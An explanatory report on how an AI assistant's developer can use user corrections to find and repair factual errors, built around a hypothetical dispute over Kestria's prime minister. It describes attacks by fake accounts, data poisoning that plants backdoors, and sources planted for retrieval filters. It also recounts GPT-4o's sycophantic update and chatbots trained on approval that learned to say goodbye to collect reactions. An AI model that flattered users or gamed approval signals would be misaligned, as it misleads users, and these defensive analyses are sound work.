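K is the price of a phone number, m is how many accounts it can verify, c is the other cost of each account, and the brackets mean rounding up. If a number costs $1 and verifies three accounts, and each account costs another 10 cents, 240 accounts cost $104. A developer that assumed one number per account would expect $264. Using published prices, Maleki and colleagues find that such estimates overstate an attacker's costs by 1.6 to 4.3 times. The developer could raise the price of verification, but honest users would pay more too. Allowing fewer accounts per number wouldn't raise costs for someone with one account, although it may shut out a family that shares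 a phone.

Attackers can also buy accounts from real people. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who got 2,290 YouTube accounts from freelancers for about $252, or 11 cents each. Software that looks for many accounts created by the same person can't be expected to catch these.

Rate limits force an attacker to buy more accounts. If each account can dispute an answer only once, faking 240 corrections to that answer requires 240 accounts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* suggests basing the limit on normal use, such as the median user's activity. A limit at the median would restrict the more active half of honest users, so a developer would probably want a looser one.

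### Detectors for coordinated accounts

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested whether software could find AI-written campaigns on Telegram. They added fake channels to a dataset of up to 195 real ones that discuss conflicts in the Middle East, so they knew which channels were fake. The scores below are the probability that a detector ranks a random fake channel as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5.

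| What the detector compares | Easy campaign | Harder campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 (copied posts) | 0.36–0.53 (reworded posts) |
| Timing | 0.95–0.97 (posts within five minutes) | 0.42–0.54 (posts spread over six hours) |
| Meaning | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87–0.94 (one vague post a day) |

Comparing links also worked perfectly until the campaign stopped including them in its posts. An attacker with a language model can reword posts, spread them out and drop the links with almost no effort.

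Despite scoring 0.87–0.94 on quiet campaigns, the detector would be little use in practice. On average, no more than one of the ten channels it rated most suspicious was fake. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, it had to flag 16.6% of the real ones. It flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli channels. Some of these groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

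Comparing meanings would probably work even less well on corrections, because honest people who correct the same mistake mean the same thing. Antonakaki and Ioannidis saw a similar problem when they replaced the real channels with AI-simulated ones, which were about 40 times more alike in meaning, and every detector failed.

A developer could look instead at what else the accounts do. If all 240 opened in the same week and have never discussed anything but Kestria, they are probably not ordinary users. But attackers can imitate ordinary behaviour. In simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena, Min and colleagues reduced a detector's accuracy to 20% by replacing about a fifth of the rigged votes with normal ones, while keeping more than 85% of the improvement in rank.

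Researchers have also looked for common control on social networks whose members are AI agents. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found at least one sign of common control, such as identical posts, in 13.7% of 27,270 agents on the site Moltbook. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) classified 66.1% of 174,458 agents as puppets. Its rules flagged 98,504 of them for posts less than a second apart, but only 27 for synchronised posting. People who inspected 200 flagged accounts agreed with the classification for about 94% of them, but this check can't show how many puppets the rules missed. An operator could avoid the rule that flagged the most puppets by adding a short pause between posts.

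### Trust graphs and voting records

Fake accounts can easily befriend one another but have more trouble befriending real people. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes SumUp, a vote-counting system based on this difference. SumUp starts from a trusted account and counts a vote only if it can trace a path to the voter through links between users. Each link carries a limited number of votes, and links far from the trusted account carry only one. A thousand fake accounts that reach the network through one real person's link therefore usually get about one vote between them.

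In tests on real social networks with simulated attackers, SumUp counted more than 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of honest users voted. Results were less clear on Digg, where users voted for news stories. SumUp marked hundreds of popular stories as suspicious, but the researchers found no obvious attack behind roughly half of those they inspected. Only 15% of Digg accounts belonged to the well-connected core, but they cast 88% of the votes. AI assistants usually have no friend network among their users, so a developer would have to ask users to vouch for one another.

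*DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, uses voting records instead of a network. It recommends items such as news stories, and gives more influence to accounts that voted for items the reader turned out to like. When the accounts a reader already trusts are giving enough help, it stops increasing anyone's influence, which makes it harder for fake accounts to earn trust by copying honest votes. The maximum number of bad recommendations grows with the logarithm of the number of fake voters, so going from a thousand fake voters to a million roughly doubles it. In a simulation based on Digg, about 12% of recommendations were bad even with 10 billion fake votes on each item.

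This protection depends on readers judging many items and on honest voters together covering most of the good ones. Like the reliability weights described earlier, it would therefore suit regular volunteers better than ordinary chatbot users.

### Proof of personhood

*Proof of personhood* is evidence that each account belongs to a different human. A developer could require a passport, or a token from an event that people must attend in person. If everyone had to attend at the same time, nobody could collect two tokens, so one campaign worker couldn't run 240 accounts.

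Yu and colleagues warn that checking passports or credit cards raises privacy concerns and scares users away. The privacy concern is greater for an AI assistant, because people tell it about their health, their marriages and their politics. A separate organisation could check the passport and give the developer only an anonymous token, but users would have to trust the organisation and the developer never to compare records, which a dissident in Kestria might reasonably refuse to do. The developer could reduce these problems by asking for proof of identity only from people who want their corrections to count for more. Everyone else could still chat and complain without it.

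Paid recruits would still pass any of these checks.

### Separating helpers from trolls

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) at Meta tried to filter feedback by user. They trained a small model to recognise offensive messages from labels supplied by simulated users. Each training set had 200 messages, about ten per user. Half of the users were helpers who labelled correctly, and the rest were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time in the main test.

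Their best filter in that test had three steps:

1. Train models on part of the data and have them predict the labels on the rest.
2. Remove every user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often.
3. Remove any other labels that disagree with the predictions.

With only helpers, the final model was wrong 4% of the time. Adding trolls without a filter raised this to 31%. Removing suspicious labels one at a time lowered it to 19%, and the three-step filter lowered it to 12%. A perfect filter would have lowered it to 8%.

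The researchers then studied 527 messages that people sent to BlenderBot 3. Considering a user's other messages identified bad ones more accurately than judging each message alone. This test concerned bad messages, not false feedback, so it is only indirect evidence about corrections.

The three-step filter failed against "gaslight trolls", who wrote subtly offensive messages and labelled them all safe. The error rate was 21% without the filter and 28% with it. The filter could also penalise the few users who know that Rask has taken office, as could weights based on agreement with the majority.

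### Filters for training data

Filtering matters more when feedback goes straight into training. *Preference data* consists of pairs of answers with a label for the better one. *SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of such data gave a model a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour triggered by a particular input. It also warns that filters based on overall statistics may discard unusual but valuable labels.

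In recent tests, filters did poorly at finding poisoned training data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones. Most filter settings found none of the poisoned examples, and the best had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.378 out of 1. Those examples were answers for a model to imitate, but *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports that filters also struggled to separate poisoned from clean preference data for models that handle images.

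Honest feedback can be so scarce that an attacker needs to add only a little fake feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on the "love" reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot gave to about 0.1% of its messages. At that rate, a million messages would bring about 1,000 reactions, and another 100 fake ones would make up 9% of the total.

In some subjects, a developer can avoid the problem by not training on user preferences. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that scoring answers by fixed rules leaves no outside preference labels to poison. A program can score answers this way for many mathematics problems.

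### Drawing reviewers at random

An attacker can use 240 fake accounts to dispute an answer, but can't choose which accounts the developer consults. Suppose the developer has 100,000 real users and 240 fake ones. The fake accounts could make up 240 of the 300 that objected without an invitation in the dispute about Kestria, but if the developer invites 15 accounts at random to review it, there is only a 3.5% chance that even one is fake. If everyone accepted invitations, the attacker would need 100,000 fake accounts to make up half of a typical panel.

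This protection weakens if real users ignore the invitation. If only 2% of them accept but every fake account does, 2,000 fake accounts are enough to fill half the seats. At the US verification price, those accounts would cost $520 instead of $26,000. Paying reviewers would help, as would inviting only people with a long history of ordinary use. Ju and colleagues suggest that helpful users might agree to judge disputes, but didn't test this.

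Random reviewers may also share a misconception or know nothing about Kestria, so they are no substitute for looking up the answer.

### Letting corrections start a check

The strongest defence is for the developer to use corrections only to choose which answers to check, and then to check those answers against sources. A needless check does little harm, so the developer can start one after 20 matching corrections instead of waiting for 240. If each correction needs a separate account, faking 20 would cost an attacker $5.20 at the US price of $0.26 per account, about the same as the $5 that a check is assumed to cost the developer.

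| | Corrections change the answer | Corrections start a check |
|---|---|---|
| Matching corrections needed | 240 | 20 |
| Attacker's cost | $62.40 | $5.20 |
| Developer's cost | Nothing | $5 |
| Result if Oblin is prime minister | 10,000 people a week get the wrong name | The answer stays right |
| Result if Rask is prime minister | The developer repairs the answer after 240 corrections | The developer repairs it after 20 |

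An attack on the first system produces false answers, while an attack on the second normally wastes only $5 worth of attention. The lower threshold also helps honest users, because 20 of them can get a real mistake investigated.

Checks can go wrong, though. If each check independently had a 1% chance of wrongly favouring Rask, 100 checks would have a 63% chance of producing at least one such mistake. The developer should therefore save each result and repeat the check only after a set period or when someone supplies new evidence.

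The attacker can also reuse accounts. If 20 accounts each dispute the same 100 answers, they still cost $5.20 but cause $500 of checks. Letting each account contribute to only five checks a month would limit the damage to $25.

### Floods that bury real reports

Even with that limit, an attacker could trigger more checks than the developer can do. Suppose the developer can do 1,000 checks a week, and honest users normally trigger about that many. With 36,000 accounts, costing $9,360, an attacker could trigger another 9,000. If the developer picked among them at random, each genuine report would have a 10% chance of being checked that week. A company that wanted an assistant to keep omitting a drug's side effect might find this cheaper than disputing the side effect.

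Checking reports of the most harmful errors first would help, but the attacker could respond by disputing answers about medicines. The developer could also give each subject its own share of the checks, so that a flood of reports about elections couldn't delay those about medicines. Within each subject, it could reserve some checks for trusted flaggers and users with good records. These reserves would disadvantage first-time users, so the developer should also check some of the remaining reports at random.

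### Sources planted for the checker

A planted source, such as a fake Kestrian newspaper, can mislead the checker as well as the users. If the checker is an AI model that searches the web, it may find the newspaper's article and conclude that Rask is prime minister.

Software that screens retrieved documents is less reliable than its test scores suggest. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) tested RAGuard, one such filter, on planted passages from earlier research. RAGuard missed 19% of the original passages, but 76% after the researchers removed an opening phrase that the attack's designers had added. Searches still retrieved 93% of the altered passages, so they remained dangerous.

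The developer can make planting sources harder by choosing its references before a dispute begins. For office-holders, it could use each parliament's official register. An attacker would then have to corrupt the register, which is much harder than publishing a website. This doesn't work for facts that have no good reference, or where a government controls the register and falsifies it.

### Honest groups that look like a campaign

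*Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains that detectors of coordinated behaviour generally assume legitimate users act with some individuality. A civics class in Kestria would break that assumption if 30 students did the same homework on the same school network and all corrected the assistant from the same textbook.

Mistakes like this could outnumber correct detections. Suppose one in twenty surges of corrections comes from a campaign. Suppose also that a detector catches 80% of campaigns and wrongly flags 16.6% of honest groups, the rates for the hardest Telegram campaign. Out of 1,000 surges, it would flag 40 campaigns and 158 honest groups, so about four in five of its flags would be wrong.

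People convinced by a campaign are especially hard to distinguish from its members. In the simulated Telegram, AI-run channels that weren't part of the campaign repeated its stories after seeing them. In each of two runs, the detector wrongly flagged roughly 65 channels, 11 of which had done this.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis advise against using any of their detectors without human review. A developer can also make a false accusation less harmful by counting a flagged group as one report instead of none. The class's correction would then stay in the queue, and a single link to the official register might be enough to get it checked. Closing the students' accounts would require much stronger evidence.

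### Appeals and a public record

If the developer rejects a correction, an appeal would let users send new evidence for someone else to examine. Appeals would most help communities that detectors flag too often. The developer should explain its evidence about Kestria without revealing what made the accounts look suspicious, since attackers would use that information. Digg kept its ranking formula secret for a similar reason, according to Tran and colleagues.

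The developer could also publish a record of the answers it changed after users objected, with the old claim, the new one, the date and the sources. If a campaign got Rask's name accepted by mistake, Oblin's supporters or a Kestrian journalist could find the entry and challenge it. The record should include important challenges the developer rejected, so outsiders could see whether the developer treats one party's corrections differently from another's. Attackers could use the record to see which campaigns had worked, but they could learn that anyway by asking the assistant who governs Kestria.

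## From a suspected error to a repaired model

Twenty matching corrections have triggered a check of the assistant's answer that Marta Oblin is prime minister of Kestria. An employee or another AI model may do the check. The checker has to find out whether the answer is wrong and, if so, where the mistake comes from, because an outdated fact in the weights and a bug in the search tool need different repairs.

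### Checking the claim

The checker first restates the dispute as a neutral, dated question, such as "Who was prime minister of Kestria on 14 May?" Asking "Has Rask replaced Oblin?" would be worse, because a search for those words will mostly find claims that he has.

Next, the checker tries to reproduce the answer. A few attempts aren't enough, because answers vary. If the assistant names the wrong person 3% of the time, twenty attempts will miss the error 54% of the time, while a hundred will miss it only 5% of the time. The attempts should cover several wordings, with search on and off, in both the finished product and the bare model. The results help to locate the fault:

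- If the assistant names Oblin only when search is off, the weights are probably out of date and search is making up for it.
- If it names her only when search is on, an old page is probably misleading it.
- If the bare model names Rask and the product names Oblin, the fault is probably in the system prompt or the serving software.
- If nobody can reproduce the answer, the fault may affect only some servers or sessions, as in the Claude cases, so the developer should keep the reports.

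The checker then consults the sources the developer chose in advance, here the parliament's official register. Ideally, the checker doesn't know how many users complained or which name they gave, because someone who knows that 240 people named Rask may stop at the first page that supports their answer. The developer can still combine the number of complaints with the checker's finding afterwards.

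Some claims need an expert, and preferably two who work separately. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) had two clinicians score the same 100 AI answers about cancer treatment on a five-point scale. Their scores correlated at 0.76 on one type of question and 0.62 on another. When the clinicians agreed, GPT-4o's scores differed from theirs by less than half a point on average, but when they disagreed, the gap was 1.3 to 1.8 points. An AI checker may therefore be good enough for clear cases but much less reliable for those that divide experts.

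The checker records one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | What the checker found | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The register shows that Rask took office on 8 May | Name Rask |
| Right | The register lists Oblin as prime minister and Rask as president | Keep naming Oblin, perhaps adding that Rask is president |
| Contested | Two rival parliaments have each appointed a prime minister | Describe the dispute |
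| Unclear | The register has been offline since April | Name Oblin as the last known prime minister, with the date |

More searching might settle an unclear case, so the developer should set a date to check it again. A contested case needs a new event, such as a court ruling.

From here on, we assume that the register shows Rask taking office on 8 May, so the 240 users were right and the assistant's answer is out of date.

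### Choosing a repair

The developer has several options, and the times below are rough:

| Repair | Time needed | Where it works | How to undo it | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A line in the system prompt | Hours | One product | Delete the line | Can change unrelated answers |
| A dated entry in the search index | Hours | Conversations in which the assistant searches | Delete the entry | Few |
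| A new test question | Hours | Nowhere until someone acts on a failure | Delete the question | None |
| An edit to the stored fact | Hours | Every product that uses the edited weights | Restore the old weights | Can damage other knowledge |
| Further training | Days | Every product that uses the new weights | Restore the old weights | Some forgetting and changes in behaviour |
| The next full training run | Months | The new model | Go back to the old model | New mistakes elsewhere |

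Restoring old weights is less convenient than it sounds, because it also removes every other improvement made since then.

Adding a line to the system prompt is probably the best quick repair for an important error. When Thede and colleagues put the correct evidence directly in the prompt, models improved by roughly 20 to 50 percentage points on every type of question, including some on which no other method helped. But a prompt can't hold every correction. With ten thousand corrections of thirty words each, the assistant would have to process 300,000 extra words in every conversation. Even one line can have side effects, as Anthropic found when its instruction to write shorter replies lowered Claude's score on one evaluation.

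A search index can hold any number of corrections, but a correction helps only if the assistant finds it. In the *MedKIT* tests, a simple keyword search put the relevant study among its top three results only about 40% of the time, and it raised accuracy on the most basic question by 11 points. The models tested had only 4 or 8 billion parameters, and current commercial assistants search much better. They still miss pages or fail to open them, so an index entry for Rask won't reach everyone who asks.

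The next full training run may not fix the answer either. Its data will include years of articles that call Oblin prime minister and perhaps only weeks of articles about Rask. So the developer needs the test question even if it has already added a line to the prompt. Without it, somebody may delete the line when switching to the new model, and the old answer could come back.

### Editing one fact in the weights

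*Knowledge editing* changes a small part of a model's weights in order to replace a fact. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, explain the idea behind ROME, a well-known method from 2022. Some layers of a language model seem to work like a lookup table. When the model reads "Kestria", it computes a list of numbers called a key, *k*. A matrix of weights, *W*, turns this key into a value, *Wk*, which later layers use to recall facts about Kestria. The editor works out a new value, *v*, that would make the model answer "Rask", and then changes the matrix:

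new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*) *k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives exactly *v*, so the edit works for this key. But the same edit changes the value for any other key, *j*, by this amount:

(*v* − *Wk*) × (*k*ᵀ*j* / *k*ᵀ*k*)

The fraction measures how much the two keys overlap. If it is 0.1 for a neighbouring country, that country's value moves by a tenth as much as Kestria's. One such shift may be harmless, but the shifts from thousands of edits can add up.

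AlphaEdit, a method from 2025, tries to prevent this. It takes a sample of facts to preserve and allows only changes that leave the values for their keys alone. Suresh and Hariharan repeated its inventors' tests, which had stopped at 3,000 edits, and then went further. These are their results for Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Number of edits | New answer more probable than the old one | Score on neighbouring facts |
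|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 89% |
| 2,000 | 99% | 69% |
| 5,000 | 49% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 53% |

After 5,000 edits, the model preferred the new answers no more often than chance. After about the same number, it also did much worse on a reading test and at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous. On a second dataset, 2,000 edits did no measurable harm to neighbouring facts. The method largely failed on two newer model families, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because their internal structure differs from what the method assumes.

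Some newer methods appear to do less damage. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports that a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000. In *ManiEdit* (2026), two competing methods reduced a model's scores on three language tests to almost zero after 100 edits, while the new method kept them near their original level for 500 edits. Both results come from the papers that introduced the methods. AlphaEdit also looked stable in its inventors' tests, so someone should test these methods on longer runs before a developer relies on them.

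A successful edit may also be shallow. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to say that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother language was English. The edited models then also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Nine editing methods failed this kind of test on all four datasets. Even when the edit taught a model that her language was *not* English, the model tended to answer "English". The edits seem to have linked her name to the word "English" with little regard for the rest of the sentence. An assistant edited in this way might name Rask when someone asks who is *not* prime minister of Kestria.

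Editing is therefore a poor choice for a developer that expects thousands of corrections and can put them in a search index instead.

### Further training

*MedKIT* is the broadest recent comparison of these repairs. Thede and colleagues tested 12 ways of updating a model on 283 findings about cancer treatments, all from 2025 or later, which they added in 48 weekly batches. They asked about each finding directly, and also used questions that reworded it, reversed it (if treatment A is worse than B, is B better than A?), or required the model to use it in an open answer.

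Further training raised accuracy by an average of 49 percentage points on the direct question, 36 on the reworded one and 19 on the reversed one. It barely improved open answers. MEMOIR, which stores updates in an added memory, did better than further training on the direct and reworded questions but worse on the reversed one. GRACE, which looks up stored edits, gained 46 points on the direct question and almost nothing once the wording changed. AlphaEdit lowered accuracy by 9 points on the facts it was supposed to add.

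The gains from further training also faded. After training on later batches, models scored 20 to 30 points lower on the earlier ones. A developer that trained a model on Kestria's new prime minister in May could find in August that other updates had partly undone that correction. Further training also mildly damaged unrelated abilities, though much less than directly editing the weights did.

All five models in the study were small, so these figures may not apply to the largest assistants. But the pattern reappeared when the researchers tried four of the methods on general facts from Wikidata. Given this pattern, a developer can't consider Kestria repaired just because the assistant now answers the original question correctly.

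### When a developer can skip the check

Amazon was using pooled user behaviour to repair its voice assistant Alexa's mistakes automatically before modern chatbots existed. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that learned from people who rephrased a failed request. When Alexa misheard a band's name and tried to "play maj and dragons", some customers gave up and others said "play imagine dragons" more clearly. The system searched three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers for rephrasings that usually worked.

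The system scored a rephrasing by multiplying the probability that people eventually reach it by the probability that it then succeeds. Suppose 60% of customers whose first request fails go on to say "play imagine dragons", and 90% of those are satisfied. The rephrasing scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The original request never succeeds, so it scores 0, and Alexa starts replacing it with the better one. The system counted a session as successful if the customer didn't interrupt it or abandon it after a failure, without requiring any sign of approval.

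Amazon updated the list of replacements every day and automatically blocked any that caused significantly more trouble than the original request. In a live trial, the system reduced failed requests by more than 30%. Three months after release, replacements that significantly helped outnumbered those that significantly hurt by 11.8 to 1. In one odd failure, Alexa replaced a request for Lil Wayne's *Carter Five* with one for *Carter Four*, perhaps because the logs covered a period when requests for *Carter Five* usually failed and people settled for a similar album.

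Amazon could let corrections change Alexa's behaviour directly because customers are the authority on what they want to hear, such as which band they are asking for. On a factual question, such as who governs Kestria, a million people can share a misconception. Each replacement was also a separate database entry, so it was easy to undo. A chatbot developer could use a similar system for misheard names or misunderstood requests, but would still need to check factual disputes.

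### Training on approval

Developers also use feedback much less specifically. During training, they score a model's answers with *reward signals*, which make highly scored answers more likely in future. A signal based on users' approval can make a model more pleasant without making it more accurate.

OpenAI normally combines several signals when training its models, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

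Before launch, automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no test for it in the launch process. It gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company later said the launch was "the wrong call". It added tests for sycophancy and said that behaviour problems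 would block future launches even if user trials looked good. In its first statement about the episode, it also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI doesn't attribute the problem to the thumbs ratings alone, and nobody outside the company can separate their effect from that of the other changes. Meta's experiment with "love" reactions is cleaner evidence, because it trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* gives these results, each from at least a million prompts:

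| Weight on predicted "love" reactions | Change in "love" reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +10% | about −5% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | about −16% | 2.8% |

Users often react to a friendly goodbye with a heart, so the model learned to say goodbye more, sometimes in the middle of a conversation. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The software that predicted the reactions was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and Meta's researchers considered it useful mainly for tone.

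The developer couldn't learn who governs Kestria from either kind of training, because a rating doesn't identify a disputed claim. The model learns a general preference from the ratings and applies it to every subject. But 240 corrections that name Rask identify one claim that somebody can look up, and the developer can limit the repair to that claim. Ratings are still a reasonable source for questions of taste, as long as other signals and tests protect accuracy.

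### Testing the repair

The weaknesses of editing and further training suggest what a test should include. For Kestria, it might look like this:

| What it tests | User's message | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The original error | Who is the prime minister of Kestria? | Teo Rask |
| New wording | Who heads Kestria's government? | Teo Rask |
| Reversal | What office does Teo Rask hold? | Prime minister |
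| Denial | True or false: Marta Oblin is the prime minister. | False |
| Use in a task | Draft a letter to Kestria's prime minister. | A letter addressed to Rask |
| History | Who was prime minister in April? | Marta Oblin |
| A nearby fact | Who governs the country next door? | The same as before the repair |
| Pressure | No, it's still Oblin. | A polite refusal to change the answer |

The developer should run each question many times in every product where the old answer appeared. It should also withhold some of the questions from whoever makes the repair, because a model trained on the test questions can pass without having learned the fact properly. Finally, it should test unrelated abilities, such as programming and refusing dangerous requests, to catch unexpected damage from the repair.

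Old conversations can supply more realistic tests. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took conversations from the previous model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write its own final reply to each one. Software then labelled the new replies. OpenAI describes this as a way to estimate how often the model produces disallowed content, but a developer could use the same method to see what a repaired assistant would have told the 300 people who objected to Oblin's name.

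OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant, as it had GPT-5.4, on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on especially difficult conversations of this kind, and 52.5% fewer on prompts about subjects like medicine and law. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a score of 4.2% on an internal hallucination test, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That test seems to measure false claims about the model's own abilities, so its results don't update the 37.3% figure.

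Tests built from reported errors can exaggerate progress. If a model gets a certain question wrong half the time, and a test includes only the conversations in which it failed, the same model would get about half of them right on a second try. For a fair comparison, both the old model and the new one must answer the test questions again.

### When pushback falls

After the repair, the developer will check whether users have stopped objecting. If the assistant now names Rask and the pushback rate drops from 3% to 0.5%, that is encouraging, but other changes could produce the same drop. The most worrying possibility is that the model has learned to agree with people.

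At the pushback rates Huang found among challenged and endorsed users, a model that went from challenging every claim to endorsing every claim would cut pushback by 60%. It would tell users who believed Oblin was still in office that she was, and users who believed Rask was in office that he was, and few of them would complain.

Pushback can also fall because the assistant has become vague, or because the users who used to object have left. A good repair can make pushback rise. If an assistant gave the common wrong answer to the Monty Hall puzzle and its developer corrected it, far more users would object afterwards.

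The developer can tell these cases apart by having people who don't see the objections check random samples of answers from before and after the change. If pushback falls and accuracy rises, the repair has probably worked. If pushback falls but accuracy doesn't rise, the developer should test whether the model changes its answer to suit the user, for example by asking the same question twice, hinting once that the user favours Oblin and once that they favour Rask.

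A repair also changes later feedback. Amazon found this with Alexa, where customers reacted to the replacement request instead of their original one. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022) reports that ignoring this caused the system, over time, to keep bad replacements and miss good ones. The developer of the Kestria assistant should therefore record which version of the model each user was answering and start a new count on the day of the repair. Otherwise, if Oblin returned to office, the 240 old corrections would still be in the total and would count against the first users to notice the change.
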